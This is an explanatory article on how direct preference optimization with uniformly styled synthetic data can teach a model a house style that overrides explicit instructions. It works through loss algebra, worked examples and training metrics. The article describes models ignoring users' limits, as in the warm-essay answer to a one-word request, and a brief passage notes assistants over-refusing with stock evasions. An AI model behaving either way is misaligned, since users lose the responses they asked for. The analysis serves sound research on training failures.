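# How preference tuning on a narrow response style can weaken instruction-following

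## Preference tuning, synthetic data and the loss of instruction-following

Preference tuning is a late stage of language model training. Developers collect many prompts, pair each with two responses, mark one response as better, and train the model to favor the better ones. Other language models now write a large share of the responses and often judge them too. This data is cheap and plentiful, but it can be very uniform. If nearly all the better responses share a distinctive style, the model can learn that style instead of what makes the responses better, and may keep using it when a prompt asks for something else.

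Suppose a developer wants a warmer assistant and tunes a model on preference pairs in which the better response is always a kind, reflective short essay. A user asks whether a tomato is a fruit and adds, "Answer in one word." The model thanks the user for the question, explains the botanist's view and the cook's view, and ends with encouragement three paragraphs later. The reply is accurate and contains the answer "yes", but it fails at instruction-following, which means doing what a prompt asks, including keeping to its explicit limits on form, length and content.

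That example is made up, but real ones are similar. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested Llama 2 70B models after direct preference optimization (DPO, a common form of preference tuning) and found that they broke length limits more often as the limits got shorter. In *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024), a prompt asked for a tweet expressing a single sentiment, and the DPO model wrote tweets for all of the sentiments. A prompt can create the same conflict without any tuning. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) describes a model that was asked to write a regular expression without using commas. Without a persona, it output only the expression. When the prompt gave it the role of an analyst, it added a professional explanation that contained commas. The model mentioned the no-comma rule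 in its response but applied it only to the expression.

### From imitation to comparison

A language model is first trained to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers start with supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to give each response a higher probability, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). The model learns to imitate these responses but gets no indication of what would have been worse.

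Preference tuning supplies the comparison. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score well with the reward model while paying a penalty for drifting from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model. They started from a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, on which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They then wrote the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities. That leaves an awkward normalizing term, but the term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The remaining loss, for a single pair, is:

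```
L = −log σ( β · [ log( π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ) − log( π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ) ] )
```

- x is the prompt, y_c the chosen (better) response and y_r the rejected (worse) one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y; θ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference tuning.
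- β is a positive number that sets how tightly the training holds the model to the reference model.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

Training lowers the average of L over all pairs. The choice of β visibly affects style. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared β values of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and found that smaller values gave longer answers. On average, the tuned models' answers were significantly longer than both the chosen and the rejected responses in their training data.

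Rafailov and colleagues call β·log(π_θ/π_ref) the implicit reward of a response. The reward margin is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, which is the whole expression inside σ in the formula. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) tracks both margin and accuracy, using a version of the loss that divides each reward by the response's length in tokens. Both measure change from the reference model, so a pair can have a positive margin even if the model still gives the rejected response a higher probability, as long as the gap is smaller than it was in the reference model.

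### One pair, worked through

Before the first update, the model and the reference model are identical. Both log-ratios are zero, so the margin is zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, for every preference pair.

If training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 12 and lowered that of the rejected one by 8, the difference is 20. With β = 0.1, the reward margin is 2, σ(2) is about 0.881, and the loss is about 0.127, less than a fifth of its original value.

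A difference of 20 means that the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, about 485 million. Small changes in token probabilities can add up to this, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens. If each token of a 400-token essay becomes about 5 percent likelier, the sum rises by 20. The difference is also 20 if ten warm words in the chosen response become 2.7 times likelier and ten curt words in the rejected response become 2.7 times less likely. The probabilities of the other words, including those that carry the facts, need not change.

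So style words alone can supply the 20. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) points out that the loss depends on a response only through the sum over its tokens. A positive margin therefore doesn't show which tokens produced it. Style here means how a response is written, including its length, layout, tone and favourite phrases, as distinct from its content. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) treats the margin as roughly the sum of a factual part and a style part, and argues that DPO learns any feature that differs systematically between chosen and rejected responses, whether or not it is relevant. A spurious feature is one that predicts the chosen label without making the response better.

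How much of a preference loss can style carry in practice? *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) gives one indication. The experiment tuned models by steering their internal features, then repeated the tuning without the features tied to style. In the smaller model the loss ended higher, at 3.90 against 2.58, yet the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, improved. The style features had been doing a good deal of the work of lowering the loss. They weren't pure decoration, though, since the same model's score on grade-school mathematics dropped from 7.05 to 1.97 without them. (The loss there is also of a different kind from DPO's, so the values don't compare with 0.693.)

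### How developers make synthetic pairs

Synthetic preference data consists of response pairs in which models wrote the responses, supplied the preference labels, or both. A model that writes the responses is called a generator. There are several common methods for making this data, and each can give the chosen responses a distinct style in a different way.

**A judge ranks responses from many models.** *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical recipe, used for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models. A pool of strong models answers 271,000 prompts, GPT-4o scores the answers, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response, with a lower-scoring one as the rejected response. Many models contribute both chosen and rejected responses, which helps to keep any one model's habits from correlating with the label. The weak point is the judge's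 own bias. Curci and colleagues cite earlier findings that length, formatting and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the answer all sway such judges. A judge that consistently prefers lists with headings will produce a dataset in which the chosen responses favor them. The effect on length can be mild. In a judge-ranked dataset that Curci and colleagues examined, the chosen response was longer in 55 percent of pairs, with a median difference of 64 characters.

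**Pairs can be labeled by model size.** Geng and colleagues labeled pairs without a judge. They took every chosen response from one small model, such as Qwen 2.5 3B, and every rejected response from an even smaller model in the same family, reasoning that the larger model is usually better. Their method matched Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks at far lower cost. But because one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any habit that distinguishes the two models also distinguishes chosen from rejected. When Curci and colleagues paired Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82 percent of pairs, by a median of 510 characters. For two Gemma 2 models, the figures were 87 percent and 723 characters. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family showed almost no difference in length, yet on mathematics problems a simple classifier could still tell chosen from rejected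 well above chance, using only marks such as bold type and hash signs.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a model answer prompts designed to draw out harmful responses, criticize each answer against a written principle, and revise it. They repeated the criticism and revision with principles drawn at random from a set of 16, then fine-tuned on the revisions. In a second stage, a model produced preference labels by choosing between two sampled responses according to a principle. A developer can also pair the two drafts directly, with the revision as chosen and the first draft as rejected. Either way, responses rewritten under the same few instructions tend to sound alike. Bai and colleagues found that over-training could produce models that added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

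A rewriting prompt reproduced in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows how hard it is to avoid a uniform style through careful wording. The prompt specifies answers that sound like a "closest and most supportive friend". It guards against the obvious side effects by requiring each rewrite to keep every fact, add no new bullet points, stay close to the original length and use no emojis. It also requires each answer to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we". A dataset built with this prompt could pass checks on length and layout and still have the same voice throughout.

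To give a model a particular personality, developers can have a teacher model play that character and train on its answers. The online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book) traces such character training in industry to Anthropic's Claude 3 and calls the process "extremely synthetic data-heavy". Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version in *Open Character Training*. They describe a character in about ten first-person statements, put these in the instructions of a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, and use its in-character answers as the chosen responses. The student model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers the same prompts without those instructions, and its answers become the rejected responses. They then train the student using DPO with β = 0.1. By design, only the chosen responses are written in character. Because the teacher and student are different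 models, any other quirks in GLM's answers also correlate with being chosen.

Original candidate data is the set of ordinary responses first collected for each prompt, before anyone rewrote them or replaced them with responses in the target style. Rewriting and role-play can both start from this data. It matters because it usually contains what the styled data lacks, including short answers where a short answer was appropriate.

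Styled data also tends to contain hidden ties, which are pairs of responses that are equal in quality but may differ in style. Yamamoto and Kawahara paired reference answers (chosen) with a model's own answers (rejected). When they checked the facts, about two thirds of the rejected answers agreed with the chosen ones, so the labels in those pairs marked little besides style. Standard DPO cannot represent ties, so it still trained the model away from correct answers. Ordinary public datasets may have a milder form of this problem. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran an independent reward model on five of them and found that in four, it agreed with the labels on only 70 to 80 percent of pairs. They suggest that some of the original choices were arbitrary or were between nearly identical responses.

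### What counts as losing instruction-following

The usual test of instruction-following is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has around 500 prompts, each with one or more instructions that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. The instructions fall into 25 types. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages the four scores that evaluators commonly report. Two count the prompts in which the model followed every instruction, and two count the individual instructions it followed. Each pair has a strict and a loose version, and the loose one ignores some surface wrapping, such as an introductory line. The scores give no credit for charming prose, because no human or model judges it.

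A checker like this can miss a drop in quality. *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) found that adding a trivial limit such as "no commas" made instruction-tuned models give much less detailed answers. A program that only looks for commas would still pass those answers.

A model can get worse at following instructions without forgetting facts. Djuhera and colleagues tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on UltraFeedback, a popular dataset of model-written pairs. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 62.30 to 62.53, while its score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 72.45 to 71.59. The drop is small, and a Qwen model tuned on the same data gained more than seven points on IFEval, so this is weak evidence that UltraFeedback does harm. But it does show that a steady knowledge score doesn't guarantee steady instruction-following. The study also shows that preference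 tuning doesn't always weaken instruction-following, since the Llama model's IFEval score rose to 80.35 when it was tuned on the Tülu 3 preference data.

Excessive refusal may also reflect what the labels happened to reward. Bai and colleagues report that their earlier assistant often answered sensitive questions with a stock "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasion. A model that over-refuses declines the task, whereas the model in the tomato example does far more than anyone asked. *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a study of long conversations with models playing assigned roles, measured faithfulness to the role, general instruction-following and excessive caution separately. This was useful because faithfulness fell over time in both kinds of conversation studied, while excessive caution rose in only one.

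Developers often tune for style on purpose, so a change in style isn't necessarily a failure. OpenAI's developer guide recommends DPO for cases where tone and style matter. A warm assistant that answers "Yes" when the user wants one word has adopted the style and still follows instructions. Warmth is a problem only when it overrides the prompt. Some methods build this distinction into the training data. *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the same two responses twice, under two different system prompts (standing instructions to the model), and swaps which one is chosen. This encourages the model to adopt a style on request.

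An average score over everyday prompts is therefore a poor measure of this failure, because most everyday prompts don't forbid an essay. Prompts whose explicit instructions conflict with the learned habit are more informative, and *Inverse IFEval* (2025) is a benchmark of such prompts. We don't yet know whether the open character models have this problem. Maiya and colleagues ran five benchmarks before and after tuning and saw little change for the two benevolent characters they tested, but those benchmarks cover knowledge, truthfulness and commonsense reasoning, and none includes a request for a one-word answer.

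## Theory: why the loss rewards a shared style

A few style words can supply a whole reward margin, but training won't necessarily use them that way. Chosen responses usually differ from rejected ones in several respects, and the model could in principle learn only the differences that matter. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyzed how DPO divides credit among these differences in a simplified model of a language model. They found that style nearly always gets some of the credit and can get most of it when the data is very uniform.

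### Responses as lists of features

The simplified model describes each response by a list of numbers, its features, written φ(x, y). One feature might record whether the response respects a length limit, and another how many bold headings it has. The model is log-linear, which means that the probability of a response is proportional to an exponential of a weighted sum of its features:

```
π_θ(y|x) ∝ exp( θ · φ(x, y) )
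```

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each feature, and the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results". Training can change the weights but not the features.

Moya and colleagues split the features into causal ones, which determine how good a response is, and spurious ones, which don't. They assume that changing only a response's spurious features would not affect people's preferences.

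Putting this policy into the DPO loss makes it much simpler, because the normalizing terms cancel, as they did in the derivation of DPO. Write Δφ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, and θ̃ for the change in the weights since the start of training. The loss for one pair is then

```
L = −log σ(z),   with   z = β · (θ̃ · Δφ)
```

and z is the reward margin. This is logistic regression, a textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a weighted sum. The formula contains Δφ as a whole and makes no distinction between its causal and spurious parts.

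For a single pair, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction β · (1 − σ(z)) · Δφ. At the start, 1 − σ(z) is one half for every pair, so the average update is (β/2) · μ, where μ is the average of Δφ over the dataset. If the chosen responses have more of some style on average, the weight on that style therefore rises in the first update. *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) reached a similar result for datasets that teach several behaviors at once. The first DPO update prioritizes each behavior according to how far apart its chosen and rejected examples lie, and how well that difference lines up with those of the other behaviors. A style that appears in every chosen response and no rejected one is among the easiest features to distinguish.

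### Where the weights settle

An early push needn't last. As margins grow, the factor 1 − σ(z) shrinks, and later updates could in principle drive the style weight back to zero. To find out whether they do, Moya and colleagues replaced the curve σ(z) with the straight line ½ + z/4, which is close to it when z is small. The average push on the weights becomes

```
(β/2) · μ  −  (β²/4) · Σ θ̃
```

where Σ is a table of averages: its entry for two features is the average, over all pairs, of the product of their differences. The push is zero when

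```
Σ θ̃ = (2/β) · μ
```

This equation is also the solution to an ordinary least-squares problem in which every pair has a target margin of 2. The weights bring the margins as close to 2 as possible across the dataset, so any feature that helps even out the margins gets some weight, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

With one causal feature (c) and one style feature (s), the style weight comes out as

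```
θ̃_s = (2/β) · ( Σ_cc·μ_s − Σ_cs·μ_c ) / ( Σ_cc·Σ_ss − Σ_cs² )
```

The numerator shows two ways style can get weight. In what Moya and colleagues call mean bias, μ_s is nonzero because chosen responses have more of the style on average. In correlation leakage, Σ_cs is nonzero because differences in style and quality tend to occur in the same pairs, so the fit divides the credit between them. Leakage can occur even when chosen and rejected responses have equal amounts of the style on average, but then the minus sign means that a positive Σ_cs produces a negative weight, and the model learns to avoid the style. Mean bias is the bigger concern for a dataset in which one house style marks all the chosen responses.

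By their theorem, if either route is open, the style weight is "generically" nonzero, meaning that it is zero only if the two terms cancel exactly. They do cancel in one important case. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to causal features. With unlimited data and no cap on the weights, minimizing the exact logistic loss then recovers the annotators' own weights, including a zero for style, however closely style and quality are correlated. Moya and colleagues used annotators like this in one of their simulations. The spurious weights rose past the predicted level and then drifted down, but were still above it when the run ended after 15,000 steps.

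For style to get weight, the labels must differ from those an annotator judging only quality would produce. It isn't enough that good responses tend to have the style. Labels in synthetic styled data differ about as much as possible, because they often record which model wrote a response, or under what instructions, without anyone comparing the two responses.

The same algebra applies to the older method's reward models. Moya and colleagues show that training them is the special case with β = 1 and starting weights of zero.

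### An example with two features

In a hypothetical dataset, every chosen response has the target style and no rejected response does. In half the pairs, the two responses also differ in compliance with the instruction, and the chosen response is always the one that complies.

| Kind of pair | Share of data | Difference in compliance | Difference in style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the chosen response complies | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
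| Both responses comply equally | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The average difference is μ = (0.5, 1), with compliance listed first, and the table of products is Σ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]]. The equilibrium equations are

```
0.5·θ̃_c + 0.5·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 0.5
0.5·θ̃_c + 1.0·θ̃_s = (2/β) · 1.0
```

Subtracting the upper line from the lower gives θ̃_s = 2/β, and then θ̃_c = 0. The solution, (2/β)(0, 1), has all its weight on style.

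This happens even though the preferred response is never less compliant than the rejected one. In the least-squares reading, style alone gives every pair a margin of exactly 2, which is a perfect fit, and any weight on compliance would push half the pairs above 2. The result depends on the pairs that tie on compliance. If every pair differed in both respects, the two features would be indistinguishable, and gradient descent from zero would split the weight evenly between them. Yamamoto and Kawahara found hidden ties of this kind in their data, where most of the rejected answers were factually fine. Such ties therefore waste training time and also shift weight toward style.

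The example goes beyond the range where the straight line is accurate. According to Moya and colleagues, the line is within 0.02 of σ(z) for margins up to 1, but only within 0.12 for margins up to 2. At a margin of 2, the line reaches 1 and training on the approximation stops, but the true value is 0.881, so real training would continue. The exact loss has no minimum on this data, because a larger style weight always lowers it.

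Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied the exact logistic loss on data that some weighted sum can classify perfectly. They proved that the weights grow forever but their direction converges to the max-margin solution, which gives every example at least a fixed margin using the smallest possible weights. Here that direction is again (0, 1), because the pairs that tie on compliance need a certain amount of style weight, and that amount is enough for the other pairs too.

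But Soudry and colleagues also showed that this convergence is very slow. If one follows the exact loss in small steps from zero, compliance contributes about 0.8 to the margin by the time style contributes 2. A training run of ordinary length therefore leaves some weight on compliance. Still, one can show without any approximation that every update on this data raises the style weight at least twice as much as the compliance weight, so the style weight always stays larger.

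### When a prompt forbids the style

The tomato question asks this model for a one-word answer. A plain "Yes" complies but lacks the style, and the warm essay does the reverse. The difference in compliance and style, plain minus warm, is (1, −1), a combination that never occurred in training.

In a log-linear model, tuning multiplies the odds of a plain reply over a warm one by exp(θ̃ · Δφ). With β = 0.1, the linearized solution has a style weight of 20 and no compliance weight, so the odds fall by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The exact loss, stopped at the point described above, gives a style weight of 20 and a compliance weight of about 8, so the odds fall by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. If the original model respected such limits 999 times in 1,000, the tuned one would respect them less than once in 100. In this second case, tuning does increase the compliance weight,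 but the style weight still exceeds it, so style prevails whenever the two conflict.

Real models don't collapse like this, partly because their features can depend on the prompt. A model might represent something like "warm essay in reply to a request for one word". A negative weight on that feature would let it be warm in general and brief on request. But if no training prompt forbids the style, this feature is zero in every training response, so training doesn't directly change its weight. The general style weight keeps growing, and any restraint the model had before tuning must now offset a stronger tendency toward the style. On this account, a model can get worse at following an instruction even if it understands the instruction as well as before.

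*MetaSteer* (2026), a study of methods for steering models through their internal activations, treats DPO as adding roughly the same direction to the model's final hidden state (the list of numbers from which it computes the next token) whatever the prompt. That would be another form of prompt-blind style weight. For one fixed pair of candidate tokens, the gap between their log-probabilities is linear in the hidden state, so a single direction raises it. In real data, the candidate tokens vary from example to example, and the algebra no longer implies a common direction. A uniform style makes one more plausible because the same favored phrases recur in pair after pair, but confirming it would take measurement.

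### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting twice as many pairs by the same method doesn't change the averages μ and Σ, apart from sampling noise. The equilibrium depends on the data only through these averages, so more data brings the weights closer to the same equilibrium, (2/β)(0, 1).

Moya and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far a trained model falls short when the prompts change, and they split the shortfall into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from the finite sample and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the data the model is used on. It doesn't depend on the number of pairs.

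If the causal features behave as before, the change in the average log-likelihood of the correct preference is, to first order,

```
(β/2) · θ̃_s · ( μ_s in use − μ_s in training )
```

A large style weight therefore does no harm by itself. If the style is favored as much in use as in training, the bracketed term is zero. On prompts that forbid the style, the better response is the one without it, so μ_s goes from 1 to −1. With the linearized weights of the two-feature example, the formula gives a drop of 2, and the loss on such a pair does rise by 2, from 0.127 to 2.127, whereas a model that had learned nothing would have a loss of 0.693.

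The experiments support the claim about data size. In one, Moya and colleagues trained small neural networks on pairs in which spurious features correlated with quality, then tested them on pairs in which the correlation was reversed. Accuracy stayed near 25 percent, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. In a linear version with 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on familiar data rose slowly, while accuracy on reversed data leveled off just below chance.

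These results apply to data drawn from the same distribution. Adding pairs of a different kind changes μ or Σ, which moves the equilibrium. For example, ties with evenly assigned labels increase the style entry of Σ but add nothing to μ.

### How well style alone predicts the label

The size of the mean bias depends on how the developers made the pairs. Curci and colleagues analyzed the cheapest method, in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. They consider a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and ask how often someone could identify the chosen response from that feature alone. The guesser picks the response that has the feature and tosses a coin if both have it or neither does.

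Let p_c be the share of the chosen model's responses that have the feature, and p_r the share of the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, the rule's accuracy is

```
p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ · [ p_c·p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r) ]  =  ½ + ½ · (p_c − p_r)
```

If the rejected model has the higher rate, the rule works in reverse, so the general result is ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|.

With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, only the chosen response has bullet points in 72 percent of pairs, and the rule is right. Both have them in 18 percent and neither does in 8 percent, and a coin toss wins half of those, or 13 percent. In the last 2 percent only the rejected response has them. The total is 85 percent, without reading a word for content. (The formula doesn't really need independence. Pairs in which both responses have the feature count equally toward p_c and p_r, so they drop out of the difference.)

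For a feature of this kind, p_c − p_r equals the mean difference μ_s in the analysis by Moya and colleagues. A developer can calculate this difference by counting, and it gives both the initial push on the style weight and the accuracy of the shortcut.

Real pairs combine many such features. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of mathematics answers. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, was 83 percent for one pair of generators and 100 percent for another.

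#### What averages can hide

A feature can look harmless across a whole dataset and still be a strong shortcut within parts of it. Suppose the chosen model uses bold type in 90 percent of its mathematics answers and 20 percent of its coding answers, and the rejected model has these rates reversed. If the dataset is half mathematics and half code, each model uses bold type 55 percent of the time overall, and the formula gives 50 percent accuracy. Within each subject, the accuracy is 85 percent. A language model can easily tell a mathematics prompt from a coding prompt, so it can learn to favor bold type in mathematics and avoid it in code.

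Curci and colleagues prove that the same formula holds for any well-defined subset of prompts when the rates are measured within that subset. For instruction-following, the relevant subset is the prompts that set explicit limits. These may be a small part of the data, and overall style rates would give almost no information about them.

#### What pooling generators does

With one fixed pair, the gap p_c − p_r is the same for every example, so each one reinforces the same shortcut. If developers instead draw the two models from a pool for each prompt, the gap varies, and the shortcut's usefulness depends on the average gap. If the earlier models with rates of 0.9 and 0.2 each write the chosen response half the time, the average gap is zero and the shortcut is no better than chance. If the bullet-point model writes the chosen response 60 percent of the time, the average gap is 0.14 and its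 accuracy is 57 percent.

Curci and colleagues state that the gap vanishes only if whoever selects the chosen response goes by quality alone and the feature is uncorrelated with quality across the pool. If stronger models also tend to write longer answers, longer answers will still be chosen more often, however large the pool is. The mixing must also happen within each subject. If one model always wins at mathematics and another always wins at code, each subject still has a fixed gap.

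Pooling can do little about a style that developers introduced deliberately. If every generator of chosen responses is instructed to be warm and reflective, p_c for warmth stays close to 1 no matter how many generators there are. A larger pool would dilute the generators' accidental habits, such as frequent bold headings, but warmth would remain the main shortcut.

### Testing the assumptions

**Linear features.** In a blog post about their paper, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, members of the same team acknowledge that the linear picture is "not literally true" of language models. Training could change how a model represents a feature, or change the model in ways that no set of weights describes. They argue that the linear picture may still be roughly right for light tuning. Language models often seem to represent features as directions in their activations,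 and adjusting the influence of existing features may be the easiest way to lower the loss.

Their test with a real language model gives this some support. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B to choose between two hotels, using data in which irrelevant details such as the street number tracked the hotel's real quality almost perfectly. The model chose correctly 92 percent of the time on similar data, 74 percent when the irrelevant details were random, and 64 percent when they were reversed. So it had learned to rely on those details, but 64 percent is still above chance, so it had also learned a good deal about hotels. Choosing between two options is also very different from writing an essay.

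Nonlinear models can have the same weakness. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network whose true task is XOR, deciding whether two signals differ. No weighted sum of the two signals can solve this task, but a simple spurious feature partly predicts the answer. The paper shows that after a short first phase of training, every neuron's weight on the spurious feature is aligned with the neuron's effect on the output. The result is for ordinary classification, not preference tuning, but it makes it less likely that the problem is an artifact of linear models. Following an unusual instruction is arguably similar to the XOR task, because whether an essay is good depends on the combination of response and prompt.

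Moya and colleagues assume that updates are small enough for margins to stay well below 1. Their equation makes this hard to satisfy, since the equilibrium fits every margin to a target of 2. The margins stay small only if the features predict the label poorly, but in a dataset with a uniform style, they predict it well. With the rates of 0.9 and 0.2, and style as the only feature, the linear equation gives style a contribution of about 1.9 to the margin. The exact contribution is the natural logarithm of 36, or about 3.6, because when only one response in a pair has the style, it is the chosen response 36 times as often as the rejected one.

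The error therefore tends to understate how much style the model learns. Moya and colleagues found the same in simulations where margins grew large. In one such simulation, correcting for the curve's flattening restored the right size of the weights and kept the direction that the linear theory predicts. Their equation predicts which features gain weight better than it predicts how much they gain. Developers can check which regime they are in by looking at z, the reward margin that DPO software routinely reports.

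The theory assumes that features divide cleanly into causal and spurious ones, but in real text it's often unclear where a feature belongs. A numbered list, for example, is a style choice that can also make a recipe easier to follow. Curci and colleagues offer a partial test for formatting marks. If a task requires a mark, both responses should contain it, so it won't help to tell them apart. This test works when both generators are competent. A weak model may omit the required mark more often, and then the mark both separates the responses and reflects quality.

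*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a more direct test. It exaggerates one feature of a response while keeping the rest as constant as possible (padding a concise answer with redundant phrases, for example), then compares how people and preference models judge the two versions. If the models favor the padded version more than people do, they overweight length. The test measures this directly instead of relying on an argument about definitions, but it depends on changing one feature without affecting the others.

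A reader of the blog post raised a harder case, in which the judges who label the data go by what looks good at a glance. That impression is then the best possible predictor of the label, so a model that relies on it has learned the labels correctly. The team agreed, but added that ties chosen by more careful judges could still reduce the model's reliance on first impressions. Earlier in the exchange, the team had distinguished two problems. A model can learn the wrong goal from correct labels, which the team's method is meant to address, or the labels themselves can reward the wrong thing. Styled preference data can have both problems. When a developer marks the warm response as chosen in every pair, the labels are right for most users on most prompts but wrong for a user who asked for one word. If the data includes no such user, that case has no label. Warmth is then neither simply causal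 nor simply spurious, because it improves many answers and worsens others, depending on the prompt.

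## What preference loss and benchmarks reveal and miss

Developers track preference tuning with metrics logged every few steps, then test the model on benchmarks. Both sets of results can look excellent when the model has mostly learned a style, because the logged metrics usually come from preference pairs that share the style and some popular benchmarks reward it.

### Reading a training log

| Measure | How to get it | What it leaves out |
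| --- | --- | --- |
| Training loss | Average the DPO loss over the training pairs; it starts at 0.693 | Whether the model learned quality, style or the individual pairs |
| Held-out loss | Average the same loss over pairs kept out of training | Any shortcut that works on the held-out pairs too |
| Reward margin | Subtract the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's | Whether the chosen response is now likely |
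| Reward accuracy | Count the pairs with a positive margin | How large the margins are |
| Chosen and rejected log-probabilities | Track each response separately | What the model writes when nobody supplies the text |
| Distance from the reference model | Average log(π_θ/π_ref) over responses that the tuned model writes itself | Whether the change was an improvement |

Loss and reward accuracy both depend on the margins, but they weight the pairs differently. A pair with a margin of 10 adds almost nothing to the loss, while a pair with a margin of −10 adds about 10. The average loss therefore mostly reflects the pairs the model gets wrong or barely right. The average margin can keep rising just because easy pairs become easier.

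A loss that falls very fast is a reason for suspicion, because quality is hard to judge. Even the independent reward model that Djuhera and colleagues ran on public datasets disagreed with many of the labels. A model that ranks 99 percent of pairs correctly after a few hundred updates has probably found something easier to detect than quality. It may have memorized the pairs, or it may have found a feature that most of them share. (For the same reason, reward accuracy on one dataset says little about accuracy on another, where style may separate the pairs less well.)

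Ordinary held-out pairs can help reveal memorization. If the model has memorized its training data, training accuracy approaches 100 percent while held-out accuracy lags behind. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this in *3D-Properties* when they trained a model on mathematics pairs. In the second of two passes through the data, the training loss was very small and the accuracy was 100 percent, which they read as overfitting. A shortcut based on a shared style is harder to detect, because held-out pairs made by the same method have the same style and the shortcut works on them as well as it did in training.

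### Held-out pairs with and without the style

The two-feature example from the theory section shows how large the blind spot can be. In that dataset, every chosen response had the target style, and half of the pairs also differed in compliance. We take the exact loss at the point where style contributes 2 to the margin and compliance about 0.8, and apply the model to several kinds of held-out pair. In the original candidate pairs below, the better response is always the one that complies.

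| Held-out pair | Margin | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Styled data, only the chosen response complies | 2.8 | 0.059 |
| Styled data, both responses comply | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Original data, the better response happens to have the style | 2.8 | 0.059 |
| Original data, neither response has the style | 0.8 | 0.371 |
| Original data, the worse response happens to have the style | −1.2 | 1.463 |

On held-out pairs from the styled data, the average loss is 0.093 and the accuracy is 100 percent. If the original candidates vary in style, and the better response has the trained style as often as the worse one does, the average loss on those pairs is 0.761, higher than before training, and the accuracy is 50 percent.

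The result depends on which original pairs the developer keeps. If no candidate resembles the target style, every pair is of the fourth kind and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371, which looks like healthy progress. So the set needs pairs in which the worse response has the style, and the developer should report the loss on those pairs separately.

Loss on the original pairs can also rise without any damage to instruction-following. The judge who labeled them may have liked bulleted lists, and the developer may be deliberately training the model to avoid them. Restricting the set to pairs where only one response breaks an explicit instruction helps, since no intended change of style should reverse those labels. Checking accuracy alongside the loss also helps, because a few confident errors can raise the average loss even if the model is steady on the other pairs. If one pair in twenty has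 a margin of −10, those pairs add about 0.5 to the average.

### Wider margins with less likely answers

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. In the worked example at the start, the chosen response's log-probability rose by 12 and the rejected one's fell by 8. Training could get the same margin and loss by lowering the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and the rejected one's by 30, which would make the chosen response about 22,000 times less likely than before.

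Yan and colleagues set out to explain why this happens in practice. They rewrite the loss for one pair as

```
L = log( 1 + α · (π_r / π_c)^β )
```

where π_c and π_r are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses and α is a constant that depends on the reference model. Differentiating by each probability gives two slopes, whose ratio is

```
(∂L/∂π_r) / (∂L/∂π_c)  =  −π_c / π_r
```

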